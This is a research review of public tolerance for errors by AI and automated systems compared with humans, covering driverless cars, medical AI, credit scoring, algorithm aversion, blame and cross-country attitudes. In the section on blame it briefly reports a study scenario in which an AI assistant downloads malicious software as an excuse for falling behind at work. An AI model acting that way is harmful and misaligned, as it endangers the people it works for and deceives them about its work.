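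Some drivers would be right to refuse the car, because it would make them less safe. Goodall's sober, attentive drivers would have about 67 crashes in this example, so switching to the car would raise their risk by about a fifth. But half of the respondents claimed an advantage over the average driver at least twice as large as that of Goodall's drivers. In the second study, half of the 896 respondents ranked themselves as safer than at least 76% of American drivers, although only about a quarter of drivers can rank that high.

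The third study casts doubt on whether this overconfidence causes the high demands. The researchers told half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants then ranked their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for everyone else. They also demanded less of human drivers than the others did, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. Perhaps people who care a lot about safety both rate their own driving highly and set high standards for machines. People's opinion of their own driving is also less relevant when they take a taxi, since the usual alternative is another driver.

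These studies also show that a high demand is not necessarily a double standard. In the third study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Only the 11-point difference reflects stricter treatment of the machine.

### Doctors and patients

Danish hospital staff said they would accept errors in 6.8% of AI reports and 11.3% of human ones, but their survey is much weaker evidence of a double standard. Lenskjold and colleagues polled people at a morning meeting, including secretaries and administrative staff, and analysed 44 answers. Everyone answered the question about humans immediately before the one about AI, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. Answers also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 9 percentage points for both questions.

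The researchers excluded one person, who would have accepted errors in 30% of human reports and 80% of AI reports. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests the gap would then fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The staff's 6.8% limit for AI was also stricter than the current performance of both the software and human readers. The software had made errors on 13% of knee X-rays in an earlier test, and human readers in a research setting had disagreed with experts on 10–14%.

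Specialists in other fields also set high standards. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents wanted AI to outperform the average specialist when screening for disease, and 80% wanted this when it helped a specialist reach a diagnosis. More respondents set this standard for diagnosis even though a specialist can catch the AI's mistakes there, so people may not judge errors only by the harm they do. One possible reason is that a specialist gains little from advice that is worse than their own judgement.

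Patients seemed to care much less about whether a human or a machine did the work when researchers asked in a different way. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, had 181 people, most with retinal disease, rank 13 ways of reading their eye scans. The options differed in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), waiting time, whether a human or AI read the scan first, and whether anyone checked the result. The researchers used the rankings to calculate how much each feature mattered.

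The error rate and the second check mattered most to respondents, who had almost no preference between a human and an AI as first reader. Their scores suggest they would prefer a 20% error rate with a human check to a 5% rate with no check. A hospital that asked only for an acceptable percentage would miss this preference. The study is limited because its participants were volunteers and about half of the people who started the survey did not finish it.

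### Credit, reoffending and everyday tools

The best evidence against a general double standard comes from a nationally representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany, reported in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021). Interviewers asked people, for example, to imagine 100 offenders at risk of reoffending and say how many a computer program would wrongly clear, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. Other questions covered the opposite mistake, credit scoring, job applications and healthy living.

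Respondents expected algorithms to be wrong in about 20–30% of cases but would accept errors in only 5–7%. Actual error rates were far above what they would accept. The researchers used a simplified measure of accuracy. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, would be wrong about 32% of the time on this measure, and the main German credit score about 19%.

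For every topic except credit, the researchers randomly assigned people to judge either algorithms or human experts. They found no consistent difference in the errors people would accept. Respondents were slightly stricter with algorithms that assessed job applicants. People aged 29 or younger accepted about four more errors per 100 from algorithms than from experts, while older people accepted one or two fewer. Everyone had answered questions about the credit algorithm first, which may have made the two groups' later answers more similar.

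A small error rate can also mean a large number of mistakes. About 21 in 1,000 Germans default on credit in a year. At the average error rates that respondents accepted, a credit score would correctly flag 20 of them, but also 58 of the 979 people who pay their debts. Nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be reliable borrowers. Respondents might have accepted less error if the interviewer had described the result that way.

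People also want more accuracy from AI at work than in their personal lives. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, analysed answers from 170 people in an online survey from September 2024. Accuracy was "extremely important" to 24% for AI tools they used at work and to 9% for tools they used in their personal lives. The shares who called it either "very important" or "extremely important" were 67% and 33%. The survey did not define accuracy or ask for an acceptable error rate, so respondents may have had different errors in mind, from a misspelt email to a wrong legal reference.

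### What people in British workshops wanted

Most surveys record people's first reactions. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers gave 84 people time to discuss the proposed British standard for self-driving cars, with an expert there to answer questions. They held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers.

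The share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging the safety of self-driving cars rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 45% to 17%.

Many participants had not realised that the "careful and competent" standard was meant to be higher than average driving. Some thought half of drivers already met it, while others thought it should mean the best 5%. The researchers showed them a graph that placed careful and competent driving above the average, and support grew as people understood this. Most participants considered the average driver too low a standard for a machine. The workshops also covered road casualties and the cars' technical abilities, so the graph may not explain the whole increase in support.

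Participants judged driving by behaviour they see every day, such as leaving space for cyclists, and few knew how many people die or suffer serious injuries on British roads. Learning the figures mostly reinforced what they already believed. Those who thought most drivers were careful found the number of casualties proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who didn't found it high.

This makes their views difficult to turn into an error rate. Participants agreed that arriving without a crash was not enough if the driver had broken rules on the way, so a car with an excellent crash record could still fail their test by cutting in front of people. When researchers described a collision, participants also rarely found enough to excuse it and usually thought a careful driver would have avoided it. Taken literally, that standard would allow almost no crashes, although many participants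 accepted that nobody can eliminate every crash in mixed traffic.

They also cared about who provided the evidence. When asked which information they would trust most to show that a car was safe, 35 chose independent certification or audits, while 16 chose data on crashes, injuries and deaths. They distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

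Similar numbers from these surveys can describe very different levels of safety. A car that is five times as safe as human drivers has 80% fewer crashes, but one that is safer than 80% of drivers could have a much smaller advantage, depending on how much drivers differ. Shariff and colleagues used both scales and suspected that some people had confused them. Their second study made confusion more likely because it gave examples of reductions in the risk of death and then asked for answers in percentiles.

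Some people may find no error rate acceptable. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* describes a 2018 survey of 1,000 Americans by the research company J.D. Power, in which 38% said they would not ride in a self-driving car whatever its safety rating. Another 45% said they would ride in one if it were 100% safe, a standard that no car can meet. And 40% said they would not trust any organisation to test the cars.

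Respondents do not have to live with their answers, because the taxi they accept or refuse is hypothetical. Most of the driving surveys also date from a time when few people had ridden in a self-driving car. Experience could make people more tolerant of errors, or less tolerant if a ride frightened them.

People now ride in driverless cars, but this doesn't show that they exaggerated their demands. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars do. That exceeds the ratios people demanded for injuries in the Chinese and South Korean surveys, so someone with those standards could ride in a Waymo car without contradiction. Waymo's record on deaths is still too short for the same comparison. Its passengers also chose to ride, so their choice is little evidence of what people who refuse would accept.

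Chatbots provide better evidence that people use systems they know to be unreliable. Doctronic's chatbot, for example, has had millions of chats about health. A chatbot user can ignore a doubtful answer or check it elsewhere, which a passenger in a moving car cannot do. But a user who doesn't notice a mistake hasn't knowingly accepted it. Otway and Cohen made the same objection to relying on accident records.

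Besanson and Todeschini suggest linking survey answers to records of what people use. Researchers could also offer people real journeys, tell them each service's crash record, and vary the price and waiting time. People's choices would show how much more they would pay or how much longer they would wait for a safer ride, and whether those amounts were larger when the driver was a machine.

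## Why a machine's error is judged differently from a person's

In surveys, people answer questions about errors they have not experienced. Psychologists have also run experiments in which people watch a machine make mistakes and decide whether to keep relying on it, or read about an accident and decide whom to blame. People judged machines more harshly than humans for the same errors in some of these experiments, but equally or more leniently in others.

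### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes this aversion. In the first experiment, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer. They saw real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how each had ranked against classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

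The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 predictions, one made 15 of its own, one did both, and a control group did neither. The first three groups saw the correct answer after each prediction. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more applicants.

The model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average and people's by 27, so the model was the better bet. Yet people who had seen both perform were much less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen the model perform, by roughly 40 percentage points when calculated from the published test statistics. The same calculation gives a gap of about 24 points in an experiment where the alternative was another person's predictions, and about 15 points in a larger one where people ranked US states by airline passengers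 and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both perform had seen the model do better.

People also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5.

| Confidence in | Control group | Group that saw only these predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (first experiment) | 3.04 | 2.49 | −0.55 |
| Oneself (first experiment) | 2.70 | 2.47 | −0.23 |
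| The model (choice against another person) | 3.30 | 2.86 | −0.44 |
| The other person | 3.11 | 2.79 | −0.32 |

In the first experiment, people who saw the model's errors lost more than twice as much confidence in it as they lost in themselves after seeing their own errors. The gap was much smaller when the model was compared with a stranger, so the apparent double standard may arise partly because people are lenient with themselves.

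High expectations probably explain another part. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen the model's predictions expected it to get 15 right, and those who had made their own predictions expected to get 8 right. Experience therefore roughly halved both estimates, but the estimate for the model dropped by 15 states, compared with 9 for the participants themselves.

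Lower expectations do not fully explain people's choices, however. Among participants in that experiment who still thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes another study in which people learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal. They kept to human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst's explanation is that people treat human judgement as the default and ask only whether the algorithm meets their goal.

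Holding a machine to an absolute target can give worse results than holding it to a parity standard, which compares it with human performance. Suppose a patient wants a diagnosis that is right 95% of the time, the software is right 88% of the time, and the doctor is right 80% of the time. If the patient rejects the software for falling short of 95% and relies on the doctor instead, the diagnosis is less likely to be right.

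### A chance of being exactly right

People can also prefer a less accurate human even when they have no bias against machines. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants and finds diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Being off by one instead of exactly right feels like a real loss, but being off by eleven instead of ten hardly matters.

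Suppose a patient wants to know how many days recovery will take, and their dissatisfaction with a forecast equals the square root of its error. A machine makes steady, moderate errors, while a doctor is exactly right half the time and far off the other half. The second illness in the table is less predictable, which adds three days to every miss.

| | Machine | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable illness:** error in days | Always 1 | 0 or 7 |
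| Average error | 1 | 3.5 |
| Average dissatisfaction | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| **Unpredictable illness:** error in days | Always 4 | 0 or 10 |
| Average error | 4 | 5 |
| Average dissatisfaction | 2.00 | 1.58 |

The machine has the lower average error for both illnesses, but the patient prefers the doctor for the unpredictable one. The three extra days double the patient's dissatisfaction with the machine because they turn a near miss into a clear miss, but they add little to the dissatisfaction with the doctor, whose bad forecasts were already far off. Dietvorst and Bharti found the same pattern in people's choices. Participants were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict, and they preferred methods whose performance varied more.

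*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies, which found that people apply this preference to forecasts in general. Suppose a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5. Their average is 3.2, their median is 4 and the most common number is 5. Someone who wants the smallest average miss should guess 4, but people with diminishing sensitivity guess 5 because it gives them the best chance of being exactly right. Statistical models usually aim to avoid large errors, so they produce forecasts that many people like less.

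This account does not explain the 2015 results. Participants in every group of the airline experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, yet many still bet on themselves. The account also applies best to estimates that can be nearly right, such as a price or a recovery time. A screening program either finds a cancer or misses it, so its result cannot be nearly right.

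### Failures at tasks that people find easy

Someone who can't add two-digit numbers almost certainly can't do calculus, so a mistake on an easy task is good evidence that a person lacks ability. It is weaker evidence about an AI system, which may miscount the letters in a common word and yet produce text in dozens of languages.

The economists Raux and Dreyfuss tested whether people interpret an AI's errors as they would a person's. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), reports strong evidence from laboratory experiments that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. They therefore read too much into its failures on easy tasks and its successes on hard ones. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users also drew strong conclusions from unhelpful answers that were less like what a person might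 have given, even when more humanlike answers contained no more information.

If this is right, a robotaxi that drives into a gate could lose more public trust than one that causes a worse crash in a situation where human drivers often crash too. A threshold based on total harm would treat the second crash as more serious.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker effect in a preregistered experiment with a more realistic task. In the experiment, 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five attempts. For some participants the failures were on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded.

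People bid an average of $0.27 after seeing one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Those who saw errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 and those who saw errors on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference small enough to be chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, so seeing them may have changed what people thought of AI without much changing what they would pay for it.

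The bids also fell less than the tool's record justified. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, each use would be worth $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five, a drop of 44%. Bids fell by 22%. People bid too little throughout, but they did not abandon the tool when it made more mistakes. The study did not compare the tool with a person, so it does not show whether people would have been more patient with someone who drew the same faulty diagrams.

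Anthis and colleagues suggest that predictability may matter more than resemblance to human ability. People rely on calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, because they know what a calculator can do. In this experiment, the errors followed a simple pattern whether they fell on easy or hard diagrams, so participants may have learned both patterns equally well.

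### Blaming one system for another's failure

A person who makes a serious mistake usually damages their own reputation more than their profession's. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that one algorithm's failure lowers expectations of other algorithms more than one person's failure lowers expectations of other people. In one of their 13 preregistered studies, people read a news story, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care had been cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

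On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.3 for the other algorithm and 4.8 for the other person. The gap was about the same among people who worked or had trained in technology. It remained in another study, where the researchers told everyone that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate so that both groups would expect the same error rate at the start. Scores on a test of AI knowledge didn't affect the gap either.

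Participants saw algorithms as more alike than people are, and this statistically accounted for the gap. When the researchers told them that the algorithms doing this work had little in common, the gap disappeared. This is strong evidence against a general dislike of algorithms as the cause, because such a dislike should have produced a gap even then.

Whether it is reasonable to distrust one AI system because another failed depends on what the two share. If one robotaxi drives into a chain across a road, every car with the same software probably has the same fault, and it makes sense to distrust the whole fleet. Agencies in Arkansas and Kentucky may use software from unrelated suppliers, in which case a failure in one state is little evidence of a fault in the other. People who generalise too widely could reject a safe system because of a competitor's crash.

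Results are less consistent for deliberate wrongdoing. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested reactions to an assistant that downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the story lowered opinions of chatbot assistants and human assistants in general by similar amounts. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and participants judged AIs or humans in general. Only the AI's behaviour affected opinions of its group. This difference may reflect familiarity with humans as much as unfairness towards AI, because one bad assistant is poor evidence about a group people already know well.

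### Intentions and outcomes

Deciding whether to use a machine again is different from deciding how much to blame it. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues compared Americans' reactions to the same scenarios with either a person or a machine acting. Their main conclusion was that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* reports that participants judged a machine almost entirely by how much harm it did, but judged a person by the harm multiplied by perceived intention. They therefore largely excused people for serious harm they hadn't intended, and judged machines more harshly for accidents. In a natural disaster scenario, they judged a machine harshly if it tried to save everyone and failed, but still thought well of a person who did the same.

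The same principle predicts leniency towards machines when a human would seem to have a bad motive. Hidalgo (2021) reports that people rated biased decisions by humans as slightly more harmful and less moral than biased decisions by machines. Longoni and colleagues note that Yochanan Bigman and colleagues likewise found less moral outrage over discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. People presumably see prejudice in the human's decision and only a faulty calculation in the machine's, even though a rejected job applicant is no better off in either case.

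Most errors that thresholds cover, such as crashes and missed tumours, are accidents, for which Hidalgo's principle predicts that people will judge machines more harshly. Some research on driving supports this. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study, led by Peng Liu, of cars that drive themselves under a person's supervision. People were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Hong in which 248 people read about crashes of varying severity and consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver.

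Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, even though both had contributed to the same death. This doesn't fit well with a general tendency to blame machines.

One possible explanation is that people look for a human to hold responsible. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about a decision that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a person or a company that had made the same decision. In other studies, people blamed service robots less than the businesses that used them. When a driver supervises the car, people have an obvious human to blame, while in a driverless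 car the nearest candidate is the manufacturer. This explanation doesn't fully account for Liu's results, because the cars in that study also had a supervising driver.

How much people blame a machine may therefore be a poor guide to how strict an error threshold they want. Someone who thinks software cannot deserve blame might still hold the company that released it to a very high standard. All of these studies used written scenarios, and people who have just lost a relative in a crash may judge differently.

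### When people prefer the machine

Aversion is also far from universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people make numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them all the same number as advice. Some thought the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. For example, someone who guessed 160 pounds, heard 180 and changed their answer to 170 had moved halfway. People moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

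The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that participants were more reluctant to use the model when it competed with their own forecasts. Professional forecasters also relied less on the algorithm than ordinary people did, which reduced their accuracy. This matters in medicine and the military, where experts often decide whether to accept a machine's output.

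These findings conflict less with the 2015 experiments than the words "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg's participants received advice without first seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's control group had not seen mistakes either, and it too was more confident in the model than in human forecasts. Together, the experiments suggest that people often trust an algorithm with numerical tasks at first and lose that trust when they see it fail.

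The type of task also matters. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and that the task does not require attention to individual differences. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task that meets both conditions, and therapy and job interviews as tasks where people want a human.

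The researchers measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. When both conditions held, *d* was 0.27 in favour of AI; otherwise it was 0.50 in favour of humans. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. Both tendencies are modest, and many individuals would have the opposite preference.

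The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The table gives *d* without the eight outliers the researchers removed. Positive values mean a preference for AI.

| | Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | Personal treatment seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Evidence that a machine makes fewer errors than humans may therefore not be enough to persuade people to accept it, for example if patients think a diagnosis must reflect their individual circumstances. The results also varied widely. Even in the most favourable combination, the researchers would expect 80% of new studies to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes some aversion.

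Most of these studies compared attitudes towards AI and humans without asking people to judge the same mistakes made by each. A patient can prefer a human doctor because the doctor listens, yet be just as upset if the doctor misses a cancer as if a machine does. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about which tasks people want machines to do, but only indirect evidence about how many errors they would tolerate.

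### What removes or reverses the double standard

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which aversion to AI disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. Dietvorst and colleagues had expected aversion to have some such limit, but in their own experiments it persisted even when the model had half the human error. A machine that beats people by 10% may therefore face more resistance than its advantage warrants, but the resistance may be much weaker if it beats them tenfold.

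People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same three researchers. How large an adjustment they could make mattered little. A radiologist who can overrule software has this kind of control, but a passenger in a robotaxi or a patient whose scan only a machine reads does not. Although this control increases acceptance, people's adjustments can make the forecasts less accurate.

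People are more forgiving of a system that can improve. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Berger and others in which people who saw bad advice lost more trust in an algorithm than in a human, unless the algorithm could learn. The belief that machines don't learn is often wrong for a fleet of automated cars, because engineers can correct a fault in every car after a single crash.

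People are most likely to judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's when they have watched the machine make noticeable mistakes, cannot correct it, and see a human as the normal choice for the job. This double standard can disappear when the machine's errors are small or when people learn that the failed system has little in common with others. It tends to reverse, with the person judged more harshly, when the harm seems to come from a bad motive or when a human and a machine share the mistake.

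### Whether more capable AI has changed people's reactions

The studies in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so they describe reactions to older systems and often to imaginary ones. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) gives a better idea of how attitudes have changed. It combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and finds a mild average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). The aversion weakened over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly when people judged the AI's competence. An article with the same title from Esade, Valenzuela's business school, says that resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

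Better AI is a plausible reason for the decline, but researchers have also changed the tasks and systems they study. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so older experiments may have overestimated aversion. The two meta-analyses also have conflicting results on robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative reactions.

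The decline may matter less for tasks where people disagree most about error thresholds. Zehnle and colleagues found more negative reactions in transport and public safety than in business, so a person who happily uses a chatbot at work may still object to a driverless car.

Familiarity with AI may change how people interpret its mistakes. In a 2026 experiment, Anthis and colleagues found signs that failures on easy diagrams put off mainly people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. The other participants may already have known that AI can fail at simple things. The researchers had not planned to test this subgroup, so the result needs repeating.

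People who view AI more favourably are not necessarily more tolerant of its errors. In Dietvorst's 2015 study, the control group had more confidence in the model than in themselves, but participants who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to use it. Users who now expect more from AI could be just as disappointed when it fails.

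## How tolerance differs between countries

Many of the experiments on how people judge machine errors included only Americans. Surveys covering many countries usually ask whether people trust or use AI, not how many errors they would accept. Someone may use a chatbot every day without trusting it, or trust AI in general and still expect a driverless car to be almost perfectly safe.

Far more evidence exists on trust in AI and its use than on acceptable error rates. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, while Liu and colleagues' comparison of acceptable death rates covers 1,048 people in China and South Korea.

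### Trust and use in richer and emerging economies

People in emerging economies are more positive about AI than people in richer ones. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. In emerging economies, 84% at least moderately accepted AI and 80% used it at least every few months, compared with 65% and 58% in advanced economies. Ipsos' survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* likewise found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than average to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

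The pattern is weaker in Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), *How People Around the World View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Pew asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table compares answers from the two surveys. Its last column shows a measure of discomfort with uncertainty, which some researchers use to explain national differences.

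| | Willing to trust AI (Gillespie) | Use AI at least every few months (Gillespie) | Mainly concerned (Poushter) | Mainly excited (Poushter) | Uncertainty avoidance (Hofstede) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | 92% | 19% | 16% | 40 |
| Brazil | 55% | 82% | 48% | 10% | 76 |
| South Korea | 44% | 61% | 16% | 22% | 85 |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 52% | 39% | 13% | 35 |
| United States | 41% | 53% | 50% | 10% | 46 |
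| Germany | 32% | 51% | 29% | 17% | 65 |
| Japan | 28% | 50% | 28% | 16% | 92 |

Which country seems most wary of AI depends on the question asked. Japanese people are less willing than Americans to trust AI, but Americans are almost twice as likely to be mainly concerned about it. Brazilians trust and use AI more than Americans do, but a similar share are mainly concerned about it.

Trust and use can also move in opposite directions. In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. A government could therefore be wrong to treat growing use as a sign that people have become more tolerant of errors.

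Countries largely agree on which use of AI they trust most. In 42 of the 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, it was healthcare, out of the applications they asked about. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, linked people's fears to a mismatch between the psychological traits they think a job needs and those they think AI has. The same person could therefore welcome AI in one job and fear it in another, which a single question about trust in AI would not reveal.

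### Acceptable risk in China and South Korea

Liu and colleagues' study allows a comparison between the two countries because people in both rated the same stated death rates. The safety factor was similar in both, at four to five, but people in the two countries differed widely in how much risk they would accept from either kind of car.

Half of the South Korean respondents would accept 2.2 deaths per million people a year from self-driving cars, while half of the Chinese respondents would accept only 0.5. This gap is about as large as the one between human and machine drivers within each country. South Korean respondents were therefore about as tolerant of self-driving cars as Chinese respondents were of human drivers. Based on the fitted curves, about 58% of South Korean respondents would accept a risk of one death per million from self-driving cars, and 56% of Chinese respondents would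 accept the same risk from human drivers.

Levels of general trust in AI would suggest the opposite. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 68% of people in China were willing to trust AI, compared with 44% in South Korea. The two studies took place years apart, and neither of Liu and colleagues' samples represents a whole country. Even so, the results are a good reason not to use trust as a measure of tolerance.

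Attitudes to self-driving cars don't follow the split between richer and emerging economies either. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* reports that in every country surveyed, more people would feel unsafe than safe in a self-driving car. Denmark had the largest share who would feel safe, at 45%, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan at 44% and Italy at 43%. The question gave no crash rate, so respondents in different countries may have assumed very different levels of safety.

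### Dilemmas and games

The best-known international study of self-driving cars, the Moral Machine experiment, measured preferences about whom a car should save, not tolerance of errors. In the study, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices in an online game. In a typical scenario, a car's brakes had failed and the player decided who should die. Players in most countries preferred to save more people and younger people, but the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

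These answers could help a government decide how a car should behave in an unavoidable crash. They don't show how often people would accept brake failure, because each scenario began after the brakes had failed. Someone who would sacrifice one pedestrian to save five might still want the car banned if its brakes failed once in a million trips. The players had also chosen to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries.

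*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) examines how people treat machines when money is at stake. It compares 600 people in Japan, who each played one of two games, with 604 people from an earlier American study. Each person played once, against either a human or an AI.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each does better by being selfish, but if both are selfish, they do worse than if they had cooperated.

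| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second player in the trust game, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Second player in the trust game, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

Americans were much more willing to take advantage of an AI than of a person. In the trust game, their odds of cooperating with the AI were about a sixth of their odds of cooperating with a human. In Japan, the odds of cooperating were about two-thirds as high with the AI as with a human, and the difference could have been chance. People in Japan also felt guiltier after exploiting the AI, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

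The national difference was clearest in the trust game, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial bias against machines in Japan. The odds of cooperating with the AI there could plausibly have been anywhere from a third of the odds with a human to slightly higher than with a human. In contrast, the earlier *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) reported that people cooperated less with machines than with humans, and that the ethnicity of a machine's virtual face could reduce this bias in both Japan and the United States.

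Neither result is strong evidence about what error rates people accept, because the players were deciding whether to be fair to an AI that had not made a mistake. Someone who feels guilty about cheating a robot might still refuse to let it drive a car.

### Testing the explanations

One popular explanation for the differences between countries is uncertainty avoidance, the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of how threatened people in a country feel by ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. If it explained attitudes to AI, people in countries with high scores should be more worried about AI.

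Across the 23 countries in Pew's survey that have their own Hofstede scores, the correlation between uncertainty avoidance and the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI is almost exactly zero. Greece has a very high score and widespread concern. South Korea and Japan also have high scores but little concern, while Americans have a low score and are among the most concerned. Finland and its neighbour Norway have similar scores, yet 25% of Finns and 54% of Norwegians were willing to trust AI. Hofstede's original data came from IBM employees around 1970, so the scores may also be a poor guide to people today.

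The quality of the human service being replaced is a more promising explanation. Software that misses 10% of tumours would double the number missed in a country where doctors miss 5%, and halve it in one where they miss 20%. If people in the first country rejected the software and people in the second accepted it, both would be applying the same parity standard.

Some survey evidence fits this account. Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of people in emerging economies had seen AI make things fairer, compared with 43% in advanced ones, and suggested that AI may fill gaps such as a shortage of doctors. *WEIRD institutions and consumers perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* found that trust in AI was lower in countries with higher income and education. It proposes that people who face corrupt or inconsistent officials may prefer an algorithm. People in countries with more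 dangerous roads also tend to expect self-driving cars to become safe enough sooner.

But this explanation fails in the one comparison that used stated death rates. China had about 188 road deaths per million people a year and South Korea about 85, so the same self-driving car would have been a bigger improvement in China, but Chinese respondents accepted less risk from it. Denmark and Sweden, which have very safe roads, also had some of the largest shares of people who would feel safe in a self-driving car.

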